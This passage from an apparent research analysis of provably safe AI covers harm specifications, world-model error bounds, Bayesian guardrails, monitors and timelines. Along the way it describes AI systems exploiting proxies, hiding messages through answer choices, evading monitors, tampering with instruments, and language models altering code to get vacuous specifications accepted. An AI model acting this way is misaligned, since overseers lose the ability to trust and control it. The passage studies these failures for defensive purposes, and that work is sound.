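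Pr(N > 100) ≤ ε

A limit on the number of deaths a system causes is easier to write than a general rule against harm, because people can count deaths without agreeing on what makes a life go well. There is also always at least one way to comply, since a system that does nothing causes no deaths.

It is difficult to choose the baseline against which harm is measured. Suppose an AI controller has run a national grid for ten years, and the engineers it replaced have moved on. The controller now cuts costs recklessly, and 200 people on home ventilators die in local power failures. If the baseline is "doing nothing", meaning the controller switches itself off tonight, those 200 are among 500 people on ventilators who would have died in the blackout. The controller has then caused no deaths that the baseline would have avoided, so it has complied with the specification. If the baseline is instead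 the former engineers, under whom five people would have died, at least 195 of the 200 would have survived.

Someone also has to decide whether lives saved can offset lives lost. Suppose an AI-run vaccination programme saves a million people, but a rare reaction kills 150 others. The specification forbids the programme because N, the number of deaths, is 150. Counting net deaths instead would permit the programme, but would also permit a system to kill 150 people in order to save 151.

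The period matters too, because a small risk allowed at each decision compounds over many decisions, as errors in a world model do.

Mathematics cannot settle these choices. ARIA acknowledges that specifications reflect judgements about acceptable risk and competing preferences. It wants ways for affected groups to deliberate over these judgements, and bargaining methods for combining their views. It also expects the judgements to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because the specification and the assumptions around it will make up a growing share of what people still have to trust.

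### What counts as causing harm

A do-nothing baseline can also miss harm that almost everyone would recognise. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. Measured against doing nothing, the drone harmed nobody, since every victim would have died anyway. Similarly, if two AI systems attacked the same power grid on the same night, and either attack alone would have caused a blackout, both could comply with the specification because the blackout would have happened even if one of them had done nothing.

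Beckers and colleagues give a definition of harm that covers the refugees. The usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. The test in their definition lets the person building the model keep some other facts as they actually were. Here, one such fact is that the rebels killed nobody, because the bomb came first. If that stays fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Halpern also co-authored, cites this work as one proposal for making "harm" precise.

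Each outcome o then gets a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the modeller chooses a default utility d, which is roughly what the person could expect. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome o for which

u(o) < d

and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome. The default separates harming people from failing to help them. A diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than a tip would have. Beckers and colleagues consider this harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one, although the causal facts are the same.

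Their definition can conflict with intuition. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after the collision, and d is 1. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so by their definition the car harmed him by choosing the less dangerous of its two options. Other philosophers had concluded that an essentially identical case involves no harm.

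Beckers and colleagues address this by defining "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The swerve then isn't strict harm, because staying on course would have led to the collision. It becomes strict harm if the modeller adds the option of alerting Bob and believes his claim that he would have escaped unhurt. If the car can only swerve or stay on course, both options harm Bob, so the specification "never harm anyone" forbids everything the car can do, while "never strictly harm anyone" permits the swerve.

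*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action instead of a default utility. In the simplest version, an action harms someone if the default action would have left that person better off. ARIA's specification has the same structure, with "do nothing" as the default. Beckers and colleagues give the counterexample of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, even though the prescription clearly harmed the patient.

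Richens and colleagues reply that strict harm is essentially their own definition, except that it takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and adds a cut-off. They also argue that in complicated cases the rival definition lets the modeller hold fixed whichever facts produce a verdict of harm. Beckers and colleagues similarly complain that the default-action approach lets the modeller choose which causal paths count.

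The two definitions weaken the claim that nobody can define harm. But people have to supply the utilities, the default and the list of alternatives, so two people who disagree about euthanasia would enter different defaults and get different answers. Such disagreement matters less for mass casualties, since hardly anyone would set the default below survival. The size of the model is a bigger problem there. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. They expect practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility, but a model of an AI system that acts throughout an economy would be large.

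### Whether narrow proxies are enough

Supporters conclude that a specification can prevent a catastrophe without describing everything people value. Ammann wants engineers to specify which states are off limits in a particular setting, separately from the system's goals. A grid controller, for example, must match supply to demand and never overload a line.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car never hits anyone" can be written as a condition on positions. Conservative rules such as this will forbid some harmless behaviour, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

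The main objection is that a plan can satisfy a proxy and still cause the harm the proxy stands for. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this themselves, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose one plan in 1,000 satisfies the proxy but causes a catastrophe, and such plans also score best on the system's task. A system that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a system that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find several and pick one of them.

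Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further on the specification itself. The system still has a reason to search for the best plan the specification allows, so proxies are least reliable for the most capable systems. Ammann's limit on the field's scope helps somewhat, because if a system can't discover new physics, people at least know the physical laws that any unforeseen route must obey.

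Human psychology has no such laws. The researcher who asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology also asked how anyone could formally specify that an AI will not exploit it. Hatfield-Dodds, in another reply to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

The obvious candidates do fail. A rule that every statement must be true is not enough, since Dickson observes that true statements and authentic photographs can mislead when someone presents them out of context. One could try to limit influence instead. Let p be the probability that a person votes for a given candidate after using the system, and q the probability if she had never used it. The rule for every person is

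|p − q| ≤ 0.01

Suppose a rule limits how far a system may shift any one person's views. A system that makes each of 10 million voters one percentage point more likely to vote for the same candidate obeys the rule and gains that candidate about 100,000 votes, while a teacher who changes one pupil's mind by fair argument may break it.

Developers can't easily leave it to the AI to determine what counts as harm, either. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that the chatbot follows it would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Learning the specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because even unlimited data is usually not enough to identify the preferences behind people's choices. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or be afraid of lifts.

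Ammann instead proposes restricting what the AI can communicate, which requires no theory of the people who receive its answers. If a verifier proves that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, an untrusted AI can only give that answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit. Where several answers are acceptable, engineers can limit how much choice the AI has. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules are equally good. The AI can convey 10 bits by picking one, and 10,000 bits over 1,000 such tasks, enough for about 200 words of text. Engineers would therefore have to limit the total as well as the bits in each answer.

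This protects people from hidden messages but rules out conversation. Ammann herself doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, so she and her critics disagree less about whether manipulation can be specified than about how much of the risk remains when it can't be specified.

Gradual loss of control is difficult for another reason, because there may be no single moment at which it happens. A simple rule is that whenever authorised people order a shutdown, the system is off within a minute. With t in minutes, that is

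order(t) → off(t + 1) for every t

An AI system that runs a country's payments, hospitals and food deliveries could satisfy this rule at every moment even if nobody dared to order a shutdown. The rule could also limit how much damage a shutdown would do. The country could then manage without the system, but people might still follow its advice on every important decision.

ARIA's baseline makes the problem worse. The more a country depends on the system, the more people would die if the system did nothing, and so the more deaths it could cause without being counted as harmful. Setting the baseline at the date of installation avoids this, but someone would then have to estimate what the country would have been like decades later if the system had never been installed.

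### When AI writes the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make specifications easier to write by suggesting them, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. The available measurements come from ordinary software, where specifications are far simpler than they would be for any of the catastrophes.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean automatically translating informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if all copies of a repeated number should be removed, [1, 3, 4]. A proof can show that a program does one or the other, but only the user knows which is right.

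Expert reviewers can miss errors in a specification. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Lahiri reports that an automated check found the gap by testing whether the specification rejected altered outputs. Across the whole evaluation, the checks also found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying mistakes.

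*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, using 14,936 specifications of short Java programs, all of which a verifier had accepted as consistent with the code. Six language models wrote most of the specifications, and two older automatic tools wrote the rest. The study found that 22.7% of them placed no condition on the program's result. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe.

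They then tested whether each specification accepted known correct results and rejected altered ones. Only 35.6% did both at least three-quarters of the time. In one example, a program swaps the case of a letter, but the specification requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The specification also excludes valid inputs such as "+". The 35.6% is a rough figure, because the measure agreed with two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications.

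Houdini, one of the older tools, produced the highest share of specifications that passed the verifier, but in 90.7% of those that included a condition on the result, the assumptions about the input ruled out every valid input. The proofs were correct but covered no real use of the programs. A safety proof that assumed conditions no power plant ever meets would pass in the same way.

Newer coding agents do better but still need supervision. Misu and colleagues gave them 120 programs from each of two benchmarks, one easier and one harder, and counted a specification as adequate only if it also passed the verifier. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate specifications for 60% of the easier programs and 25% of the harder ones. These shares rose to 75% and 41% when a tool scored its drafts on example inputs and outputs. With the same tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude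 Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% on the easier programs and from 23% to 28% on the harder ones, though the second gain could be due to chance. With the tool, Claude Code also submitted more specifications that the verifier did not accept.

People can correct some of these errors if a tool shows them the right cases to judge. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A similar tool could show a safety board scenarios that one draft specification forbids and another allows. ARIA is funding work on tools that show auditors such edge cases, along with counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

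But Misu and colleagues had a correct program for every task, which they could run to obtain right answers and then alter to make wrong ones. Auditors have no such reference for a society that keeps control of its AI systems. They would have to invent scenarios, such as the grid controller or the 10 million voters, and could miss dangerous ones that nobody thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once. As with layered safeguards, this helps only if the specifications have different gaps, which is unlikely if one AI model drafts them all.

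## How closely models can match reality, and when a guarantee says nothing

Even if the specification is right and the proof is flawless, a guarantee holds only in the world model. How well it applies to the real system depends on how large a gap the model's errors can create between the model and reality. In some settings, engineers can limit that gap and stop it growing. In others, the errors add up until the upper bound on the probability of harm reaches 100%, or modellers allow for so many possibilities that no useful action passes the check.

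### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a model assigns a 50% chance to a coin landing heads and the true chance is 51%, the distance is 0.01. Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one. Let H be the number of steps.

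One random number between 0 and 1 can decide both coins. The model's coin lands heads if the number is below 0.50, and the real coin lands heads if the number is below 0.51, so they differ 1% of the time. Any two distributions at distance e can likewise be sampled together so that the results differ with probability at most e.

Now run the model and the world side by side from the same state, with the same AI system choosing the actions. As long as they still agree, the chance that they part at the next step is at most e. The chance that they part at some point in H steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, which is never more than H × e. If they never part, harm happens in both or in neither, so

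Pr(harm in the world) ≤ Pr(harm in the model) + H × e

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for a model that is only probably right covers the case where the probability of harm calculated from the model is zero.

| Error per step (e) | Steps (H) | H × e | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | Harm may be 10 percentage points likelier than the model predicts |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | The bound is vacuous |
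| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Just enough for a one-in-a-million claim |

The last row leaves no room for any harm the model predicts, so in practice e would have to be smaller still. Measurement alone can rarely show that a model is this accurate. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a single unmodelled event with a one-in-a-billion chance takes about 3 billion observations in which the event never occurs, and e has to hold in every state. Such accuracy has to come from a well-tested theory, such as the physics of falling water.

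Better mathematics helps a little. The exact expression 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ gives 63% in the second row instead of 100%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a sharper bound for a related setting, in which rewards count for less the further off they are. It shows that the usual bounds overestimate how probability errors compound and become vacuous when the distant future counts almost as much as the present. But when H × e is small, the exact and simple forms nearly agree (0.095 against 0.1 in the first row), so a one-in-a-million claim over 1,000 steps still needs an error of about one in a billion per step.

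The error also has to be small for every action the system might choose. If a model is exact for 999 of 1,000 plans but predicts the highest profit for one that would cause an explosion, a planner that maximizes predicted profit will choose that plan.

Total variation can be too strict a measure. If a model predicts a water level of exactly 800 mm and the true level is 800.5 mm, the two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous after one step, even though half a millimetre wouldn't matter to an engineer. Control engineers usually bound the size of the error instead and rely on feedback to stop it growing.

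Suppose that each second a controller removes a tenth of any deviation from the target level, while disturbances add at most 1 mm. If the deviation starts at 10 mm or less, a second later it is at most 9 + 1 = 10 mm, and by the same reasoning it never exceeds 10 mm. This guarantee doesn't depend on H. The H × e bound assumes that any departure from the model may end in harm, which is about right if a system's first serious error is irreversible but much too pessimistic if the system corrects its own errors.

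### Allowing for more than one model

Modellers who don't trust a single distribution can supply a set of them and have the verifier use the worst, an approach called imprecise probability. A robust decision process does this at every step. Let W(s, t) be the worst-case probability of harm from state s with t steps left, and let P(s, a) be the set of distributions that action a might lead to. Then

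W(s, t) = min over a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of the average of W(s′, t − 1) under p ]

The system picks the action whose worst case is least bad. If P(s, a) contains every distribution within e of some model, the worst one moves a probability of e to harm at each step, so the total probability of harm over H steps is again about H × e. A set of distributions gives a better bound only if it encodes real knowledge, such as the fact that a tank cannot fill faster than its inlet pipe allows.

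Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this idea to separate accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate, and enough for a proof, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, she argues, a guarantee doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

A sound over-approximation can drop probabilities. The model tracks a set of states that contains the real one, and its next set must contain every state the real system could reach next. Suppose sensors show that the level in a tank is between 790 and 810 mm, and the level rises by 0 to 10 mm a second. After n seconds without a new reading, the model allows any level from 790 to 810 + 10n mm. After 20 seconds the upper end is 1,010 mm, above a limit of 1,000 mm. The verifier must reject any plan that leaves the valve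 open that long without a reading, even if the real level has hardly moved.

A conservative model can therefore fail by forbidding too much. Suppose a gust can push a delivery drone up to 2 metres before it recovers. If the model allows every such gust, the drone must stay at least 2 metres from any wall. This is easy in an open street, but in an alley 3 metres wide the drone is always within 1.5 metres of a wall, so the verifier rejects the flight, even if such gusts come only once a century.

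The engineers could allow only for pushes of up to 1 metre, which leaves a strip 1 metre wide down the middle of the alley. But the model would then no longer be sound, because stronger gusts can occur. If one arrives in one second out of a million, a ten-minute flight meets one with a probability of up to 0.06%, and 10,000 flights meet about six. The bound is again H × e, where e is now the chance per second of a gust outside the set the model allows for.

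Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat people in the same way. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest that it specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check them all. If a self-driving car's model allowed everything a pedestrian could physically do, the car would have to crawl past every occupied pavement. Excluding sudden dashes into the road would let it drive normally, but someone would then have to estimate how often people dash. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, scoffed at the idea that sound approximations could be informative. That is too sweeping, since the water tank has an informative one, but it is fair for any model that has to cover whatever a person might do.

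### Learning the set of models from data

Bengio and colleagues' *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, which first appeared in 2024 and has since been revised, uses data to choose which models belong in the set. It compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One unknown member is right, but a majority vote may overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's.

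Implausible theories should not be able to block an action, so the method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as observations arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory is above a limit C.

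Under the main theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. The highest estimate among the remaining theories is then at least the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action. The proof uses the inverse of the probability that the method gives to the true theory. This quantity is positive and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. There is therefore at most a 5% chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior value.

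Unlike the H × e bound, this one doesn't get worse with time, but it assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the method can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that each theory gives a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations, that a single cautious theory is sufficient after enough data, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

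The main theorem's guarantee requires cautious behaviour. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α must be below one in 20,480, so a theory 20,000 times less likely than the leading one can still block an action. More data can quickly shrink the list of theories able to do this. If the true theory and a rival each have a prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and each observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under the rival, about 1,000 observations are enough to remove the rival.

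Data cannot rule out a theory that matches the truth on everything observed and differs only about harm. Such theories can make the guardrail overcautious, which Bengio and colleagues list first among their open problems. This caution can also be useful. For example, one theory might define harm as actual harm, and another as harm recorded by instruments. The two agree as long as the instruments work, so a small enough α will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the instruments as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

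The guardrail tests used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories of how the machine pays out. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise, a game lasts 25 rounds or until the guardrail rejects every arm. Each setting was tested over 10,000 games.

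With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the only range the theorem covers here, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' estimates. The estimates were too high, which errs on the safe side, far more often than the theorem guaranteed for larger values of α, but mainly because of the harmless arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

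Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit, C, was 10%. The limit applies to each round, and 25 rounds at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A developer who wants to bound the risk over a year of use therefore has to set a far stricter limit on each action.

The experiment is a favourable case because its short list of theories was certain to include the true one. Outside such settings, nobody can write down an exactly correct theory. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations instead, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling everything. They also plan to estimate the probabilities with neural networks, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's errors.

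### The same trade-off inside a network

Ammann notes that a world model may itself contain small neural networks. To prove anything about such a network without running it on every input, a verifier needs a simplified description of it, and the errors in that description also add up.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all inputs. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. Checking them all gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, which they used as a measure of the proof's length.

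Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs by using what they had learned about how the networks work. Each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. They used this structure to show that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the rest. The table gives the average result across the 151 networks.

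| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shortest proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one technique for adding error terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A short proof with a cruder bound on one part of the network | 2 million | 0.0003% |

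The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points weaker. A further 16-fold reduction weakens the bound by at least another 25 points. All five proofs are correct and concern the same networks, so the last one is vacuous only because of how its bound treats errors.

Gross and colleagues traced the main obstacle to small errors with no known pattern. One part of the network is the product of several matrices, and approximating that product by its single largest component leaves little error. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

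If 100 factors are each 1% too high, their product is about 170% too high. If the errors go in random directions, the product is typically off by about 10%. A proof has to allow for the first case unless someone can show why it doesn't happen, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates, which would mean giving up the proof. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, takes this approach.

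*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of how a network works. A better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The paper also implies that a bound generally guarantees nothing unless someone has explained the network's mechanism, so proofs about larger networks depend on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. The longest inputs Gross and colleagues could check exhaustively were four numbers long.

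### Whether coarse models are enough

Dickson thinks the physical and biological world is too complicated to model closely enough for such guarantees. He argues that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which had 2 billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were no more complex. Collecting the starting data would be just as hard. Dickson cites a multi-year project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

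Ammann replies that these figures matter only for exact predictions, such as how often a patient will cough. Her check on whether a virus can enter human cells needs only a model of how each pair of proteins interacts, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people, whatever else is true of their bodies. This removes nearly all of Dickson's 10¹⁸, and is the debate's best example of a coarse model that could still be sound.

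The screen isn't sound yet. The modellers would have to show that a virus can't enter a cell other than through the pairs they model, and that their predictions never miss a pair that lets one in. If the predictions miss one such pair in 100, the screen lets through one dangerous virus in 100 when the viruses are chosen without regard to the screen. But an attacker who can test designs against the same predictions will choose one that the screen misses. Ammann says the full plan, which also involves antibodies and monitoring for outbreaks, is too hard for current capabilities.

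Her other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it entirely in a simulation that they had fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three simulated springs were good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has certified a bound on the error of those springs. The robot is therefore good evidence that a coarse model can support good average performance in a game, where a mistake only loses a point. It is little evidence about whether such a model can support a guarantee in settings where a mistake might kill someone.

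Besides requiring a well-understood domain, Ammann excludes domains dominated by chaotic dynamics, where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so each extra ten days of prediction requires measurements about a thousand times finer. A sound model of such a system soon has to allow almost any outcome.

She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, about 10,000 kettles will be on, give or take a few hundred. A grid operator can plan for that without predicting what any single household will do. The prediction fails when households stop acting independently, such as when a televised match reaches half-time or an attacker switches on a million hacked appliances at once.

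Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. The scenarios that worry people most involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough for an adequate world model. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the AI system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses and can correct its course along the way, whereas the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the system might choose.

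A world model does make its assumptions explicit, but that doesn't show that they are good enough to support a number.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Since no model is perfect, supporters rely on run-time monitors, which hand control to a simpler backup when sensor readings don't match the model. In the version Ammann describes, as in ARIA's first plan, the verifier only has to confirm that the backup could still recover. She adds that checking as few as two steps ahead can be enough.

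With short horizons, each prediction starts from a fresh measurement of the real system, so an error can't build up unnoticed inside the model. This does not reduce the sum of the errors, because 5,000 two-step checks cover the same 10,000 steps.

A monitor with a backup can make a vacuous bound informative. Let q be the highest chance, for any kind of departure from the model, that the monitor misses it or the backup fails to recover in time. The expected number of departures is at most H × e, so they add about H × e × q to the bound on the probability of harm. With 10,000 steps, an e of one in 10,000 and a q of one in 1,000, the monitor and backup reduce this addition from 100% to 0.1%.

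This works only if q is small for departures that nobody anticipated. Monitors are good at detecting events that the model rules out, such as a level above the top of the tank. They are much slower to detect that a probability is slightly wrong. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one takes about 10,000 tosses, the number at which the gap reaches two standard errors. If e is 0.01, H × e reaches 1 after 100 steps, so the harm could come long before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

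The backup needs a model too, though usually a smaller one, since stopping a car safely takes less knowledge than driving it across a city. Some applications have no safe state to return to. Switching off a power grid or withdrawing a patient's treatment is itself harmful, and once someone has released a virus, no controller can take it back. A monitor also helps less against an AI system that understands it, because the system may choose actions whose harmful effects the sensors don't detect. In that case q could be close to 1.

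Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring and anomaly detection are an excellent idea, but he wrote that they "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises absolute safety, but it doesn't refute a conditional guarantee that the system will stay safe as long as the model holds, and that the backup will very probably recover when the model stops holding. Such a guarantee is useful if people can test q, the probability that the backup recovers. They can test it by deliberately breaking the model's assumptions and counting how often the backup succeeds.

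### Where a bound is informative now

The best current bounds come from systems whose errors do not accumulate. Control engineers often prove this with a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system stays safe. For a system with random disturbances, suppose the certificate V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001, however long the system runs. The same reasoning applies to the share price in the Bayesian theorem.

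Finding such a function by hand is impractical for many complex systems, so researchers train neural networks to propose one. A verifier then has to check that V has the required properties in every state the model allows. As with proofs, the search doesn't have to be reliable, because the verifier checks its result. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA suggests this approach for a neural network that controls a power grid, because an ordinary proof that the grid stays stable may be infeasible. It also cites 2026 work by Capucci and Myers on assembling certificates for a whole system from certificates for its parts. This could matter for large systems, where checking every state of the whole at once takes too much computation.

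A certificate gives a bound that doesn't depend on the time horizon, but the model can still be wrong. If the real disturbances are larger than the modelled ones, V may rise on average, and the figure of 0.001 no longer applies. The table gives this reference's own judgement of where people can control the model's error.

| Domain | What limits the model's error | Bounds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Definitions of the programming language and processor | Informative, unless an attacker interferes with the hardware |
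| Machines with simple physics | Known limits on disturbances, and feedback | Informative if sensors and timing are as assumed |
| The same machines under neural controllers | As above, with a certificate or a monitor | Informative for single machines whose physics engineers can write down |
| Power grids and supply chains | Physical laws, and averages over many people | Plausible in normal conditions, weak against coordinated attacks |
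| Viruses and the human body | Partial theories of single steps, such as cell entry | No sound bound yet |
| Conversation and individual behaviour | Almost nothing | Vacuous, or so strict that they forbid most uses |

The first row has the best evidence. ARIA reports that formally verified components, among them the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. These attacks tested the model as well as the proof, because the testers could look for anything the model had left out.

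The evidence in the second and third rows is real but narrower. Engineers have compared the repaired water-tank controller only with recorded plant data, and the 2025 proof for a car with a neural controller depends on a monitor. Neither bound covers events outside its model, such as a burst pipe or a driver on the wrong side of the road.

ARIA's programme could change the fourth row before it ends in 2027. Its thesis sets a goal of building systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup under one certificate, but it gives no measured bounds. A convincing result would need three figures from a real grid or supply chain: the bound on the probability of failure, the share of useful actions that the verifier rejects, and how often real data fall outside the set the model allows. All three are needed because a team can make any one of them look good by letting the other two get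 worse.

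## Whether the work can finish in time

Two researchers who agree about specifications, models and proofs can still rank provable safety very differently if one expects dangerous AI within two years and the other expects it around 2050. A bound on a power grid's failures does not contain a dangerous AI system that a company has already released, so short timelines count against any programme that takes a long time. The size of this penalty is easy to calculate. But the progress that brings dangerous AI closer also makes proofs easier to produce, so the programme may get shorter too.

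### Timelines as a discount

Call the arrival of the AI systems that a guarantee is supposed to govern the deadline. Suppose it has the same chance of coming in every year in which it has not yet come. Let m be its median, the number of years after which it is as likely as not to have arrived. The chance that it is still to come is 1/2 after m years and 1/4 after 2m years. A programme that needs N years therefore finishes first with probability

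P = 2^(−N/m)

which is the "arrives in time" term of the six-term product. An m of 24 means a chance of about 3% each year, and an m of 2 means about 29%.

| Years the programme needs (N) | m = 24 | m = 5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 8 months | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

If two funders agree on the other five terms, the one with m = 24 values an eight-year programme about 13 times as highly as the one with m = 2. If AI help cuts the work to two years, the ratio falls below two.

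The chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio N/m, so an advance that halves both N and m doesn't change it. If m falls from 24 to 2, cutting the programme from eight years to two recovers part of the lost chance. Recovering all of it would require finishing in eight months.

The formula treats N as known, so it understates the chances of programmes whose length is uncertain. Suppose the work is equally likely to take 2 years or 14, an average of 8. With an m of 2, the chance of finishing first is about 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from the two-year case. Using the average for N gives only 0.06. A funder with short timelines should therefore care more about the chance that the work will be quick than about its average length.

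Assuming a constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Someone who is sure dangerous AI is at least two years away, but expects it soon afterwards, should give a two-year programme a chance near 1 of finishing in time and a four-year programme a chance near 0. With m = 2, the formula gives 0.50 and 0.25.

### What the published forecasts predict

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this "automated coder" milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

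The group's favourite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a later update from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo puts the uplift at 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and assumes that the automated coder will arrive when uplift reaches 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

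The projected date depends heavily on the starting value. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks understates the effect. Starting from 1.04, the same method requires 8.9 doublings and gives a date of 2030. Employees of the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and starting from that value gives a date of autumn 2027.

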